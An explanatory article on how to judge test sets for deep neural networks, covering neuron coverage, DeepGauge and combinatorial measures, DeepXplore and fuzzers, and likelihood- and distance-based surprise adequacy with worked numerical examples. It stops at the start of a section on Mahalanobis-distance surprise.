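# Surprise adequacy and other measures of test adequacy for deep learning systems

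## What would make a test set for a neural network adequate?

A test adequacy measure scores how thoroughly a set of test inputs exercises a system. For ordinary software, the usual measure is the share of the code that the tests run. A neural network's behaviour is not written as branches of code, so since 2017 researchers have developed other measures. Neuron coverage, the earliest, counts how many of the network's neurons the test inputs activate. Surprise adequacy measures how far the network's internal response to each input lies from its responses to its training data. Researchers still disagree about whether a test set that scores high on either measure will expose a network's errors.

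### Coverage in ordinary software

Suppose a program sets ticket prices so that passengers under twelve pay half fare and everyone else pays full fare. A test with a thirty-year-old runs the full-fare line but not the half-fare line. Statement coverage is the fraction of executable statements that the tests run. Decision coverage, also called branch coverage, is the fraction of branches that the tests take, and this first test takes one of two. Adding a test with an eight-year-old brings both measures to 100%. Both tests would still pass if the programmer had typed "twelve or under" by mistake, so full coverage doesn't prove that the program is correct.

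Testers use coverage because tests cannot find a bug in code they never execute (Inozemtseva and Holmes, 2014, *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*). Nobody can count the faults still hidden in a program, so developers use adequacy as a stand-in, according to *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set* (Chen, Gopinath and colleagues, 2020). At the time of *Code coverage at Google* (Ivankovic, Just and Fraser, 2019), Google computed coverage for a billion lines of code a day. The US aviation standard DO-178B requires full coverage of a stricter kind for the most critical aircraft software, for which the tests must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself.

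Researchers disagree about how well coverage stands in for the ability to find faults. Inozemtseva and Holmes assembled 31,000 test suites for five Java programs, planted small faults in the programs and counted how many each suite caught. Among suites with the same number of tests, coverage and fault detection correlated only weakly to moderately, and stricter kinds of coverage did no better. Chen and colleagues object to holding size fixed, because in practice better coverage and more tests come together. They would ask whether tests chosen for coverage catch more faults than the same number of tests chosen at random. There is less disagreement about low coverage. Arguelles, Ivanković and Bender (2020), writing for Google's testing blog, advise developers to look at what the tests missed, since that is more informative than the coverage percentage.

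### Where a network keeps its behaviour

Code coverage is close to worthless as a measure of test adequacy for a neural network, because a few inputs can execute all of the code. In *DeepXplore*, Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) fed ten randomly picked inputs to each of 15 networks, which classified digits, photographs or malware, or steered cars. For each network, the ten inputs executed every line of Python code, and for most a single input was enough.

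Branch coverage would be no more useful. The code is largely a fixed sequence of multiplications and additions, and a photograph of a cat goes through the same sequence as a photograph of a lorry. Their outcomes differ because of the numbers the program multiplies by, called weights. These were set by an automatic procedure called training, not by a programmer. Training adjusted the weights until the network gave mostly correct answers on a large collection of examples.

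A neural network does its arithmetic in units called neurons, which are arranged in layers. Each neuron takes the outputs of neurons in the previous layer, multiplies each by a weight, adds the results and applies a simple function to the sum, such as one that turns negative sums into zero. The last layer produces one number per class, say 0.7 for cat, 0.2 for dog and 0.1 for lorry, and the network predicts the class with the highest number.

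An activation trace is the list of output values of chosen neurons when the network processes one input. If a layer of three neurons outputs 0.9, 0 and 0.2 for a picture of a cat, the trace is (0.9, 0, 0.2). Another cat might give (0.8, 0.1, 0.2), and a lorry (0, 0.7, 0.6). Traces are the natural thing to measure because they differ even between inputs that run the same code. Pei and colleagues found that, on the same ten inputs that ran every line of code, at most 34% of neurons had an output above 0.75, and at most 1.5% did in the three photograph classifiers. This share has room to rise as tests are added, but the comparison doesn't show whether it rises with the number of errors found.

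### Accuracy and the cost of labels

Developers normally check a neural network by training it on one part of their data (the training data) and testing it on the rest (the test data). MNIST, a widely used collection of handwritten digits, has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. A network's accuracy is the share of test images it classifies correctly.

Accuracy is an average over the test set, so it depends on what the test set contains. Pei and colleagues imagine a network that sorts pictures into faces and cars and mistakes a face with a red nose for a car. If five of 10,000 test pictures show clowns and the network gets all five wrong, accuracy drops by 0.05 of a percentage point. If the random split put no clowns in the test set, accuracy does not drop at all. They also found a real error in a steering network built to Nvidia's DAVE-2 design, which correctly turned left on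 one road image but turned right, into the guardrail, on a slightly darker copy. Collecting more data of the same sort may not help much, because test data usually fail to represent the data a system will meet later, as Zhang, Harman and colleagues (2019) note in their survey, *Machine Learning Testing*. Adequacy measures are motivated by the worry that high accuracy on a poor test set leads to what Abbasishahkoo, Dadkhah and colleagues (2023), in *TEASMA*, call unwarranted confidence. A tester therefore has to judge the test set before trusting the result.

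Two kinds of unusual input come up throughout this literature. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that the model gets it wrong. For example, a network might classify a picture of a 7 as a 2 after pixel changes too faint to notice. An out-of-distribution input is unlike anything the training data represent, such as a photograph of a shoe given to a digit classifier. The altered 7 still has a correct label, but none of the ten digits is correct for the shoe. Both kinds are distinct from the ordinary, badly written 7s that a postal scanner processes every day.

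To find out that the scanner misread that 7, we need a person who knows it is a 7. The right answer attached to an input is its label, and labels are the main expense in testing a network. Some need an expert, and even an expert may struggle. Pei and colleagues point out that a security professional often cannot tell whether a file is malicious without running it. Computation is much faster than labelling by hand. *CAFD* (Abbasishahkoo, Dadkhah and Briand, 2026) proposes a method that ranks all 50,000 test images of ImageNet, a large photograph collection, in about 840 seconds. A person who needed ten seconds per image would take some 139 hours to label them. A score that needs only the network, its training data and the unlabelled test inputs is therefore appealing, because a tester could use it to reject a weak test set, or pick out the inputs worth labelling, before paying anyone to label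 them.

### Wrong predictions and faults

A wrong prediction is one incorrect output for one input, whereas a fault is a cause that may produce many wrong predictions. In the ticket program, the fault would be the mistyped comparison, and every twelve-year-old who buys a ticket triggers it.

A neural network's errors fall into groups, although they can't be traced to a mistyped line of code. *Supporting Safety Analysis of Image-processing DNNs through Clustering-based Approaches* (2023) gives the example of a system that estimates where a person is looking and goes wrong when the face turns left and hides an eye. Researchers can also plant faults, as they did for *Exposing Previously Undetectable Faults in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) by training image classifiers on skewed data. One classifier relied on a cloudy sky to recognise palaces, so a thousand pictures of other buildings under cloud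 could yield a thousand wrong predictions from that one fault.

Outside such planted cases, the number of faults has to be estimated. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity* (Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2021) describes a procedure that several later studies use. It gathers every training and test input that the network gets wrong. A second, pretrained network turns each image into 512 numbers that describe its content, and the procedure adds two more, for the correct class and the predicted one. One algorithm compresses these lists of numbers, and another groups the lists that are similar. Each group counts as one fault, and errors that belong to no group are discarded as noise. For one small network on MNIST, the procedure grouped 8,055 wrong predictions on training images and 1,215 on test images into 85 faults, after discarding the noise.

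Errors that look alike may have different causes, so Aghababaeyan and colleagues tested whether errors in the same group shared a cause, using two networks that classify small photographs. They retrained each network on its original data plus 85% of the images in one group, then tested it on the remaining 15%, all of which it had previously misclassified. Averaged over the ten largest groups, the first network classified 66.64% of these images correctly after retraining, compared with 27.74% of the images in other groups. For the second network, the figures were 69% and 29.8%.

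The gap gives the method some support. However, the grouping used the correct and predicted classes, so a group may be little more than "deer taken for horses", and extra deer pictures would help with similar deer whether or not the errors share a single cause. The gains of nearly 30% on the other groups suggest either that the groups overlap or that any retrained network corrects some of the old errors. A fault count made this way is best read as a rough estimate for one network under one choice of settings.

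Even a rough estimate of the number of faults changes how test sets compare. Suppose two sets of 100 images each contain 20 wrong predictions, all from one group in the first set and from 15 groups in the second. Their error counts are equal, but a developer can learn far more from the second set about what to repair. In *CAFD*, Abbasishahkoo and colleagues call comparisons by failure rate "highly misleading" for this reason. But counting faults gives a confusion that users meet hourly the same weight as one they meet once a year.

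### Four jobs for one score

The same score may serve different purposes. Guo, Tao and colleagues (2025) reviewed 89 papers on coverage for neural networks in *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* and found that it was used to judge test sets, generate new inputs and reduce the cost of labeling. A fourth use is choosing data for retraining.

To justify scoring a whole test set, a researcher would draw many sets of equal size, score each one, and check whether the sets with higher scores expose more faults. The usual measure is rank correlation, which compares two orderings and runs from -1 to 1. It is 1 if sets A, B and C fall in the same order by score and by faults found, and -1 if one order is the reverse of the other. The sets are kept equal in size because adding inputs can raise both coverage and the number of faults found, but never lower them. Even when the correlation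 is good, a tester still needs to know what score is high enough. In *TEASMA*, Abbasishahkoo and colleagues examined seven networks and found strong relationships between several adequacy scores and the rate of fault detection, but most were far from linear and their shapes varied widely between networks, so a score of 0.6 may be reassuring for one network and poor for another.

Test prioritisation, or ordering inputs for labelling, requires a score that distinguishes between individual inputs. Studies commonly evaluate such scores by ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong prediction scores higher than a randomly chosen right one. If two wrong predictions score 9 and 4 and two right ones score 5 and 1, the wrong prediction scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the ROC-AUC is 0.75. Random ordering gives 0.5 on average. But a tester who can label only 100 inputs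 cares mostly about the top of the list, so some studies count the distinct faults found within a fixed labelling budget. Any score built from traces should also outperform the network's own uncertainty, which is easy to compute. In the *CAFD* experiments, DeepGini, a simple uncertainty formula that favours inputs where the network spreads its probabilities over several classes, selected 100 images out of 10,000 and found about 61 distinct faults. CAFD, a trained combination of several signals, found about 75.

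A score can also guide a program that alters existing inputs step by step and keeps the changes that raise the score. A fair test of the score compares this search with the same search run for the same time without the score, and counts distinct faults among inputs that still make sense. Failure on a digit deformed until no person could read it is not evidence against the network. Counting every failure can easily inflate the result because, as Pei and colleagues observe, tiny changes to one failing image produce any number of others with the same root cause.

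The value of inputs chosen for retraining depends on how well the retrained network performs on data that played no part in the selection, compared with a network retrained on the same number of inputs chosen another way. Pei and colleagues made a similar comparison by adding 100 generated images, 100 random images or 100 adversarial images to the 60,000 training digits.

A measure that does one of these jobs well may not do the others well. A score could rank all 100 inputs that a network gets wrong above those it gets right, which gives a perfect ROC-AUC, even if the 100 are near-copies of one image and expose a single fault. Blurred or ambiguous pictures often cause errors, but retraining on them may improve the network little. A test set can also reach high coverage when the network handles every input correctly.

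The type of error matters as much as the job. According to Aghababaeyan and colleagues, researchers have mostly validated coverage measures on adversarial examples. They cite studies in which coverage rose with the number of misclassified inputs when the test sets included adversarial examples, but showed no significant correlation with it when all the inputs were natural. Adversarial examples probably increase both coverage and misclassifications, in which case the correlation reflects how many of them each test set contains.

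## How does neuron coverage score a test set?

Neuron coverage (NC) is the share of a network's neurons that at least one test input activates. A neuron counts as activated if its output exceeds a threshold chosen by the tester. Pei and colleagues introduced the measure as a counterpart to code coverage, with neurons in place of lines of code. For a test set T and a threshold t:

NC(T, t) = (number of neurons whose output exceeds t for at least one input in T) ÷ (number of neurons)

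The printed formula for neuron coverage requires a neuron's output to exceed the threshold t on every input. That must be a mistake, because in the accompanying text a neuron is covered once a single input activates it.

The NC of a test set depends on the activation threshold. Suppose a network's four neurons output (0.9, 0.1, 0.6, 0.0) for one image and (0.7, 0.2, 0.55, 0.1) for another. At a threshold of 0.5, both images activate only the first and third neurons, so NC is 50% and the second image adds no coverage. At a threshold of 0.05, the first image activates three neurons and the second activates all four, so NC is 100%.

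Pei and colleagues used thresholds of 0, 0.25 and 0.75 in different experiments. At 0.75, the 10,000 MNIST test images covered 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% of the neurons in three digit classifiers, while a test set of PDF files covered every neuron in three malware detectors.

They argue for the measure on the grounds that each neuron tends to respond to its own feature of the input, so an inactive neuron stands for a rule that the tests have not exercised. As evidence, they ran 200 pairs of digit images through a network of 268 neurons. Each image activated about 84 neurons on average. Two images of the same digit shared about 74 active neurons, and two images of different digits shared about 46. NC therefore responds to the variety of classes in a test set. The experiment doesn't show whether NC also responds to the difference between a neat 8 and a badly written one that the network misclassifies.

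The threshold also causes problems. Where layers produced outputs in different ranges, Pei and colleagues rescaled them for each image, so that the lowest output in a layer became 0 and the highest became 1. Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2018), in *DeepGauge*, object that a scaled value then means something different for each input. If a layer outputs 2, 4 and 10 for one image, the 4 becomes 0.25. If it outputs 2, 4 and 5 for another, the 4 becomes 0.67 and crosses a threshold of 0.5. They also object to using one threshold for all neurons. A neuron whose output always stays near 0.1 will never count as covered at 0.5, however varied the tests are.

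### Measures based on the training range

In DeepGauge, Ma and colleagues replaced the common threshold with a separate range for each neuron. The tester runs the training data through the network once and records every neuron's lowest and highest output. Outputs within this range count as ordinary behaviour, and those outside it are corner cases. DeepGauge has measures for both regions because errors may occur in either.

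K-multisection neuron coverage (KMNC) divides each neuron's range into k equal sections and measures the share of all sections that the test set reaches. In the four-neuron example, suppose every neuron's training outputs ran from 0 to 1. With k = 2, both images put the first and third neurons in their upper halves and the other two in their lower halves, so the test set reaches 4 of the 8 sections, and KMNC is 50%.

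A larger k makes the measure more sensitive. At k = 4, the first neuron's outputs of 0.9 and 0.7 fall into different sections, so the second image now adds a section and KMNC is 5 of 16. But each input can reach only one section per neuron, which limits how high a small test set can score. At k = 1,000, a set of 100 images cannot score above 10%.

Neuron boundary coverage (NBC) is the share of regions outside the neurons' training ranges that the tests reach. Each neuron has two such regions, one below its training minimum and one above its maximum. Strong neuron activation coverage (SNAC) counts only the upper regions. Both are zero in the example. If the first neuron had never exceeded 0.8 in training, its output of 0.9 would cover one of eight regions for NBC (12.5%) and one of four for SNAC (25%).

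SNAC was higher than NBC in most of the DeepGauge experiments, and Ma and colleagues suggest that the activation function may be the reason. Their networks used a function that turns negative sums into zero, so a neuron that output zero on any training image can never go below its training minimum. If this is true of every neuron, NBC cannot exceed 50%.

Top-k neuron coverage is the share of neurons that rank among the k most active in their layer for at least one test input, so it doesn't use the ranges. If the four neurons form one layer, top-1 coverage is 25%, because the first neuron is the most active for both images.

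The table gives each formula, where N is the number of neurons, and its value for the two images when all training ranges run from 0 to 1.

| Measure | Formula | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| NC, threshold 0.5 | neurons above the threshold for some input ÷ N | 2/4 = 50% |
| KMNC, k = 2 | sections reached ÷ (k × N) | 4/8 = 50% |
| NBC | (neurons above their range for some input + neurons below it for some input) ÷ (2 × N) | 0/8 = 0% |
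| SNAC | neurons above their range for some input ÷ N | 0/4 = 0% |
| Top-1 coverage | neurons most active in their layer for some input ÷ N | 1/4 = 25% |

DeepGauge also counts top-k patterns, the distinct combinations of the k most active neurons from every layer. On large networks, this count is nearly the same as the number of images. Two large classifiers each produced 4,999 patterns for 5,000 ImageNet photographs at k = 1.

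To test whether the measures respond to errors, Ma and colleagues scored the ordinary test images for five classifiers, then scored them again with an equal number of adversarial examples added. NC barely changed at any of four thresholds, but the new measures generally rose. For LeNet-4, a small digit classifier, adding examples from the JSMA attack raised KMNC at k = 10,000 from 39.7% to 52.3%, NBC from 9.1% to 16.2% and SNAC from 13.5% to 27.7%. The researchers take this as a sign that tests with higher coverage are more likely to find defects, though they add that higher coverage may not reveal new ones.

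The comparison is weaker than it looks because, for the digit classifiers, the second set had 20,000 images and the first had 10,000, and size alone can raise coverage. A better control would have been 10,000 more ordinary images. The result also depended on the attack. The Carlini-Wagner attack, which looks for the smallest alteration that produces an error, left SNAC for LeNet-4 unchanged at 13.5%, so a tester could add thousands of images designed to make the network fail without changing the score.

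### Combinations of neurons

NC and the measures in the table count each neuron separately, so a test set can reach full NC without exercising many combinations of neuron states. In *Combinatorial Testing for Deep Learning Systems*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2018) adapted combinatorial testing from ordinary software, where most faults involve only a few interacting parameters. Their tool, DeepCT, treats a neuron as on if its output is above zero and off otherwise, so any two neurons in a layer have four joint states. Two-way dense coverage is the share of these states, over all pairs in the layer, that the tests produce. Two-way sparse coverage is the share of pairs for which the tests produce all four states.

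In the example, the first image turns on every neuron but the fourth and the second image turns on all four, so NC at a threshold of zero is 100%. But four neurons make six pairs with 24 joint states, and the two images produce only nine of them. Dense coverage is therefore 37.5%, and sparse coverage is zero because no pair shows all four of its states. The number of pairs grows quickly with layer size and reaches almost half a million for 1,000 neurons.

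Ma and colleagues tried DeepCT on two small networks, using 50 digit images for which 10,000 random alterations each had produced no error. DeepCT found an adversarial example for every image on both networks. It also raised two-way sparse coverage above 90%, whereas random alteration had left it at 1% to 2%.

DeepCT generates its inputs with a mathematical solver, which looks for the smallest change to an image that produces a chosen joint state. Random alteration does not target a particular joint state, so the result may be due more to the solver than to the coverage criterion. Ma and colleagues also doubt that the solver would scale to networks of practical size.

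Sun, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Testing Deep Neural Networks*, pair neurons in neighbouring layers instead. They adapt MC/DC, the aviation rule that tests must show each condition affecting the decision by itself. They treat a neuron in one layer as the condition and a neuron in the next layer as the decision. Two inputs cover the pair if the first neuron switches on or off between them, no other neuron in its layer switches, and the second neuron also switches. In the example, only the fourth neuron switches between the two images, so they would cover its pairing with any neuron in the next layer that also switches.

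This is sign-sign coverage. Three variants accept a large change in value instead of a switch, in the first neuron, the second or both.

Sun and colleagues proved that a test set with full sign-sign coverage must also have full NC, because a neuron that switches between the two inputs of a test pair is on for one of them. NC is much easier to satisfy. On ten small digit networks, their generated tests reached between 87% and 100% sign-sign coverage, and between 6% and 19% of the test pairs were adversarial examples. They note that a few of the non-adversarial tests would have been enough for high NC. A tester who relied on NC could have stopped after those tests without finding an error.

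### Coverage as a guide for generating inputs

Pei and colleagues designed NC to steer a search as well as to score a test set. Their tool, DeepXplore, needs at least two networks trained for the same task and some unlabelled inputs to start from. It works as follows:

1. Take an image that all the networks classify alike, say as a car, and choose one of the networks at random.
2. Choose a neuron that no test input has activated so far.
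3. Compute a score for the image: the other networks' probabilities for "car", minus λ₁ times the chosen network's probability for "car", plus λ₂ times the output of the inactive neuron.
4. Calculate how a small change to each pixel would affect the score, and alter the image in the direction that raises it.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the networks disagree about the image. Then save it, update the record of activated neurons and start again with another image, until NC reaches its target.

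The weight λ₁ controls how hard the search pushes the chosen network away from its original answer, and λ₂ controls how hard it pushes for coverage. Constraints keep the images realistic. One allows only brightening or darkening the whole image, and another adds small black rectangles that imitate dirt on a lens.

DeepXplore uses disagreement between networks in place of labels. If one network classifies an image as a face and the others classify it as a car, at least one of them is wrong, so nobody has to label the image to detect a mistake. DeepXplore therefore cannot find a mistake that all the networks share. It may also fail when the networks are nearly identical. For two digit classifiers whose training sets differed by a single image, the search stopped after 1,000 steps without finding a disagreement.

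Pei and colleagues ran DeepXplore on 15 networks with 2,000 starting inputs per network, and found between 789 and 2,000 inputs for each that caused disagreement. Finding one took less than a second on average on a laptop. The generated inputs covered 34.4% more neurons than the same number of random test inputs and 33.2% more than adversarial examples. DeepXplore reached 100% NC on every network within about 200 seconds. For the image classifiers and steering networks, this figure excludes the fully connected layers, in which each neuron takes input from the whole previous layer, because some neurons there were very hard to activate.

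Pei and colleagues tested whether the coverage term improves the tests by running the search on MNIST three times with λ₂ set to 1 and three times with it set to 0. With the term switched on, NC was little more than one percentage point higher, and the search found 10% to 14% fewer disagreements. The generated images were 7% to 30% further from their starting images, measured by the sum of the changes in all pixels. They regard this distance as a sign of diversity, which they value more than the number of disagreements.

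The distance is a poor measure of variety, though, because the search in this experiment could only brighten or darken an image. A larger distance mostly means a larger change in brightness. The experiment did not count distinct faults.

Pei and colleagues labelled the generated images by a majority vote of the networks, then retrained three digit classifiers on them. This improved accuracy by 1% to 3% more than retraining on random or adversarial images did. But they had generated the images by searching for disagreement between the networks as well as for coverage, and the search for disagreement may have contributed more to the gain.

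Later tools are fuzzers, which search without a second network. A fuzzer tries many altered inputs and keeps those that increase coverage. *DeepHunter* (2018) describes one that works on batches of images. It selects a batch, decides how many times to alter each sampled image, makes the alterations at random and discards any image that has become meaningless. The network then classifies the remaining images. If they raise coverage, the fuzzer adds the batch to a pool and can alter it again later. The alterations should leave the correct label unchanged, so a changed prediction points to an error. DeepHunter can use NC or the DeepGauge measures as its signal, according to *Is Neuron Coverage Needed to Make Person Detection More Robust?* (2022).

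NC still has this role in *Tensor-Based Batch Fuzzing with Adaptive Perturbation Scaling for Deep Neural Networks* (2026), whose fuzzer keeps an input for further alteration if it activates a neuron that no earlier input has activated. The fuzzer in *TensorFuzz* (2018) instead stores the activations of earlier inputs and treats a new input as interesting if its activations are not close to any of them.

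All these searches are based on the assumption that wider coverage makes errors more likely to turn up, as Guo and colleagues put it in their survey. Later studies tested this assumption directly.

### Two objections to counting

Coverage is a property of a set of inputs and is little help in judging any single one. Kim, Feldt and Yoo (2018), in *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy*, point out that some inputs naturally activate more neurons than others, so it isn't clear why an input with higher NC should be the better test. A tester could instead measure how much each input adds to the set's coverage, but that depends on the order in which inputs are added. In the four-neuron example at a threshold of 0.5, whichever image comes first adds 50% and the other adds nothing.

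KMNC is no more helpful for a single input. If every neuron's output lies within its training range, the input reaches one section per neuron and scores exactly 1/k, so a neat 7 and an ambiguous one would get the same score. An output outside its range reaches no section, which lowers the score, even though an unfamiliar input may be the more useful test.

Counting also ignores how far an activation is from those seen in training. If a neuron's training outputs ran from 0 to 1, outputs of 1.01 and 50 both cover its upper region, so NBC and SNAC count them equally. Kim and colleagues argue that this distance matters because a network is likely to make more errors on inputs unlike its training data. They proposed measuring how far an input's whole activation trace lies from the traces of the training data, which gives each input its own score.

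## How is the surprise of a single input calculated?

Kim and colleagues define an input's surprise adequacy (SA) as the distance between its activation trace and the training traces. In a postal scanner's network, a neat new 7 has low surprise because its trace is close to those of many training 7s. A coffee stain across the 7 may move its trace far from all of them, which would make its surprise high. Calculating SA does not require the image's correct label.

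Kim, Feldt and Yoo (2023) explain in *Evaluating Surprise Adequacy for Deep Learning System Testing* that "surprise adequacy" refers to an adequate amount of surprise. Very familiar inputs reveal few errors, while very strange ones may never occur in use. A traffic sign would have high surprise for a classifier of animal photographs but would be a poor test.

The score has three main variants. Likelihood-based SA (LSA) depends on how densely the training traces lie around the new one. Distance-based SA (DSA) divides the distance to the nearest training trace by the distance from that trace to another class. Mahalanobis-distance SA (MDSA) measures how far the new trace lies from the average training trace. LSA and DSA appeared in 2018 and MDSA in 2020.

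### A detector for adversarial examples

The idea behind LSA is slightly older than surprise adequacy. Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, used the density of training traces to detect adversarial examples. They assumed that natural images occupy a small region of the space of all possible images, and that an attack pushes an image out of that region. If a network reads an altered 7 as a 2, the image's trace should differ from those of real 2s.

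They took traces from the last hidden layer, just before the output, where they expected each class to form a simpler shape than in raw pixels. For each new image, the detector estimated how densely the training traces of the predicted class lay around the image's trace, and it treated a low density as a sign of an attack.

To check this reasoning, Feinman and colleagues followed a few MNIST digits through an attack that alters an image in many small steps. The density fell for the original class and rose for the wrong one, and the two curves usually crossed near the step where the prediction changed. The full detector also measured how much the network's output varied when some of its neurons were switched off at random. Together, the two measures separated adversarial digits from ordinary and noisy ones with a ROC-AUC of 0.926.

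Kim and colleagues describe LSA as an extension of this work. They turned the density into a score that rises as the density falls, added DSA, and used both measures to judge test inputs rather than to block attacks.

### Preparing the traces

The calculation starts in the same way for all three variants:

1. Choose a layer of the network.
2. Run the training data through the network, and record each input's trace in that layer and its predicted class.
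3. Drop neurons whose outputs barely vary across the training data. This step is optional for DSA and MDSA.
4. Run the new input through the network, and record its trace and predicted class.
5. Compare the new trace with the traces of training inputs that the network assigned to the same class.

The choice of layer can change the results considerably. Kim and colleagues also calculated DSA from all of a network's neurons at once, but they could not do this for LSA because the calculation lost too much numerical precision.

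The third step removes neurons whose variance is below a threshold, by default 0.00001. Density estimation scales distances by how much the training traces vary, and it fails if a neuron has the same output for every training input. In the 2023 experiments, one MNIST classifier had 128 neurons in the chosen layer. The default threshold left 120 of them, a threshold of 0.001 left 70, and a threshold of 0.01 left four.

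The filter can affect LSA erratically. On the same classifier, Kim and colleagues used LSA to detect adversarial examples from the Carlini-Wagner attack. The ROC-AUC was 0.69 with no filter, 0.34 at the default threshold and 0.64 at a threshold of 0.0001, although these settings differed by at most 17 neurons. DSA stayed between 0.96 and 0.97 throughout.

Filtering may also discard useful information. If a neuron outputs zero for every training image and then responds strongly to a new one, the response is evidence that the image is unusual. SNAC would count that neuron as newly covered, whereas LSA excludes it.

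### Likelihood-based surprise

LSA uses kernel density estimation, a smoother relative of the histogram. A histogram counts how many training values fall into each bin. Kernel density estimation instead centres a bell curve on every training value, and averages the heights of all the curves at the point of interest. The average is high where training values crowd together. For an input x with trace a(x), and n training inputs x₁ to xₙ in the predicted class:

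f(x) = [K(a(x) − a(x₁)) + … + K(a(x) − a(xₙ))] ÷ n

LSA(x) = −log f(x)

K is the height of the bell curve at a given distance from its centre, and a setting called the bandwidth controls the curve's width. The minus sign makes the score rise as the density falls.

For example, a layer's single neuron might output 0, 1 and 2 for three training images. With a bandwidth of 1, the bell curve around each output is 0.399 high at its centre and 0.242 high one unit away. A new image with an output of 1 is at the centre of one curve and one unit from the centres of the other two, so the density is (0.242 + 0.399 + 0.242) ÷ 3 = 0.294. Its LSA is −log 0.294, or 1.22, using the natural logarithm. An image with an output of 5 is three, four and five units from the training outputs, so the density is only 0.0015 and its LSA is 6.49.

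LSA depends on the bandwidth. Feinman and colleagues point out that a bandwidth that is too small produces a spiky estimate with gaps, and one that is too large smooths everything out. In the example, a bandwidth of 0.2 gives an LSA of 0.41 at an output of 1 but 2.84 at 1.5, even though 1.5 is halfway between two training values. A bandwidth of 5 gives 2.54 at an output of 1 and 2.85 at 5, so the score hardly separates a typical value from a remote one.

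Kim and colleagues set the bandwidth by Scott's rule, the default in SciPy, the Python library they used. The rule multiplies the spread of the training traces by n^(−1/(d+4)), where n is the number of traces and d is the number of neurons. For 5,000 training images and one neuron, the multiplier is 0.18, so each bell curve is much narrower than the class. For 120 neurons it is 0.93, so the curves are almost as wide as the class and probably blur much of its internal structure. Ten times as many images would lower the multiplier only to 0.92.

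This blurring matters when a class has more than one typical form. Suppose some people write 7 with a crossbar and others without, and a neuron outputs 0 and 1 for two plain training 7s, and 9 and 10 for two crossed ones. Scott's rule gives a bandwidth of almost 4. An output of 5, far from all four training values, then gets an LSA of 2.94, slightly lower than the 2.95 for an output of 0, which a training image produced. At a bandwidth of 1, the output of 5 would correctly get the higher score, 9.60 compared with 1.83.

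With Scott's rule, LSA works best if the traces of each class form a single cluster. SciPy's *Kernel density estimation* tutorial recommends the estimator more generally for data with one peak. Multimodal variants of SA first divide the traces into clusters.

Comparing an input only with training data from its predicted class makes LSA more sensitive to errors. Suppose the training outputs are 0, 1 and 2 for class A and 9, 10 and 11 for class B, and the network assigns a new input with an output of 10 to class A. With a bandwidth of 1, its LSA is an unremarkable 1.92 against all six training values, but 34.0 against class A alone. Kim and colleagues note that an input may be surprising as an example of its class even if it isn't surprising among the training data as a whole.

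LSA values from different classes are not on the same scale. If two classes are alike except that the traces of one spread out 10% more in each of 100 neurons, the more varied class has a density lower by a factor of 1.1^100 at matching points. Its ordinary members would therefore score about 9.5 higher. A tester who ranks all digits by LSA may partly be ranking the classes by how varied they are.

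LSA has no natural zero either. Unlike a probability, a density can exceed 1, which makes LSA negative. In the first example, a bandwidth of 0.1 gives −0.29 at an output of 1. The 2023 experiments allowed for values as low as −200 on one network. A single LSA value is therefore hard to interpret without others from the same network and settings.

Density estimation can also fail outright. *Surprise Adequacy*, the documentation of a Python library (dnn-tip) that implements all three variants, warns that density estimation is numerically unstable and recommends MDSA instead. When the library cannot avoid a failure, it tries to return a surprise of 0, which a tester might mistake for an ordinary score.

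### Distance-based surprise

DSA uses two straight-line distances between traces. The first runs from the new trace to the nearest training trace of the predicted class, called the reference point. The second runs from the reference point to the nearest training trace of any other class. The score is the first distance divided by the second:

DSA(x) = (distance from a(x) to its reference point) ÷ (distance from the reference point to the nearest other class)

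Suppose a layer has two neurons, so each trace is a point on a plane. The training traces of class A are (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), and those of class B are (4, 0) and (5, 1). The network assigns two new inputs to class A, with traces (2.5, 0) and (−1.5, 0).

For the input at (2.5, 0), the reference point is (1, 0), which is 1.5 away. The nearest B trace to (1, 0) is (4, 0), at a distance of 3, so DSA is 1.5 ÷ 3 = 0.5. For the input at (−1.5, 0), the reference point is (0, 0), also 1.5 away. The nearest B trace to (0, 0) is (4, 0), at a distance of 4, so DSA is 1.5 ÷ 4 = 0.375.

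Of two inputs equally far from class A, the one on the side facing class B has the higher DSA. Kim and colleagues designed the ratio this way because they consider inputs near the boundary between two classes more surprising and more valuable as tests. The ratio also doesn't depend on the scale of the neurons' outputs. If every output doubled, both distances would double and DSA would stay the same.

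However, DSA only roughly indicates how close an input is to the boundary. Its second distance starts from the reference point, not from the new input, so DSA ignores the direction in which the input departs from its class. The inputs at (2.5, 0) and (1, −1.5) are both 1.5 from the same reference point, so both have a DSA of 0.5. But the first is exactly halfway between the two classes, while the second is 3.35 from the nearest B trace.

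The second distance is also why DSA needs classes. A distance of 1.5 means nothing without another distance to compare it with, and DSA gets that comparison from the gap between classes. A network that predicts a steering angle has no other class to measure to. Kim and colleagues argue instead that, without class boundaries, a trace could be far from another training trace and still lie in a crowded region. But a trace that is far from its nearest neighbour does not lie in a crowded region.

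DSA makes few assumptions about the shape of a class, which may be curved or split into several clusters. An input midway between the clusters of plain and crossed 7s would be far from every training 7, so it would score higher than a typical 7 of either kind unless its reference point were also much further from other digits. But DSA assumes that gaps separate the classes. If there were an A trace at (1, 0) and a B trace at (1.01, 0), an A input at (1.1, 0) would score 0.1 ÷ 0.01 = 10, even though it is very close to its own class.

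A single odd training input can have the opposite effect. Weiss, Chakraborty and Tonella (2021), in *A Review and Refinement of Surprise Adequacy*, point out that a new input near a noisy training trace will wrongly look unsurprising. If one badly scanned training image of class A had produced the trace (−1.5, 0.1), the DSA of the input at (−1.5, 0) would fall from 0.375 to 0.02. Weiss and colleagues suggest computing DSA from only the least surprising training inputs in each class, which should leave out most of the noise. They see no need for this with LSA, because a single outlier adds little to the density around it.

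### Mahalanobis-distance surprise

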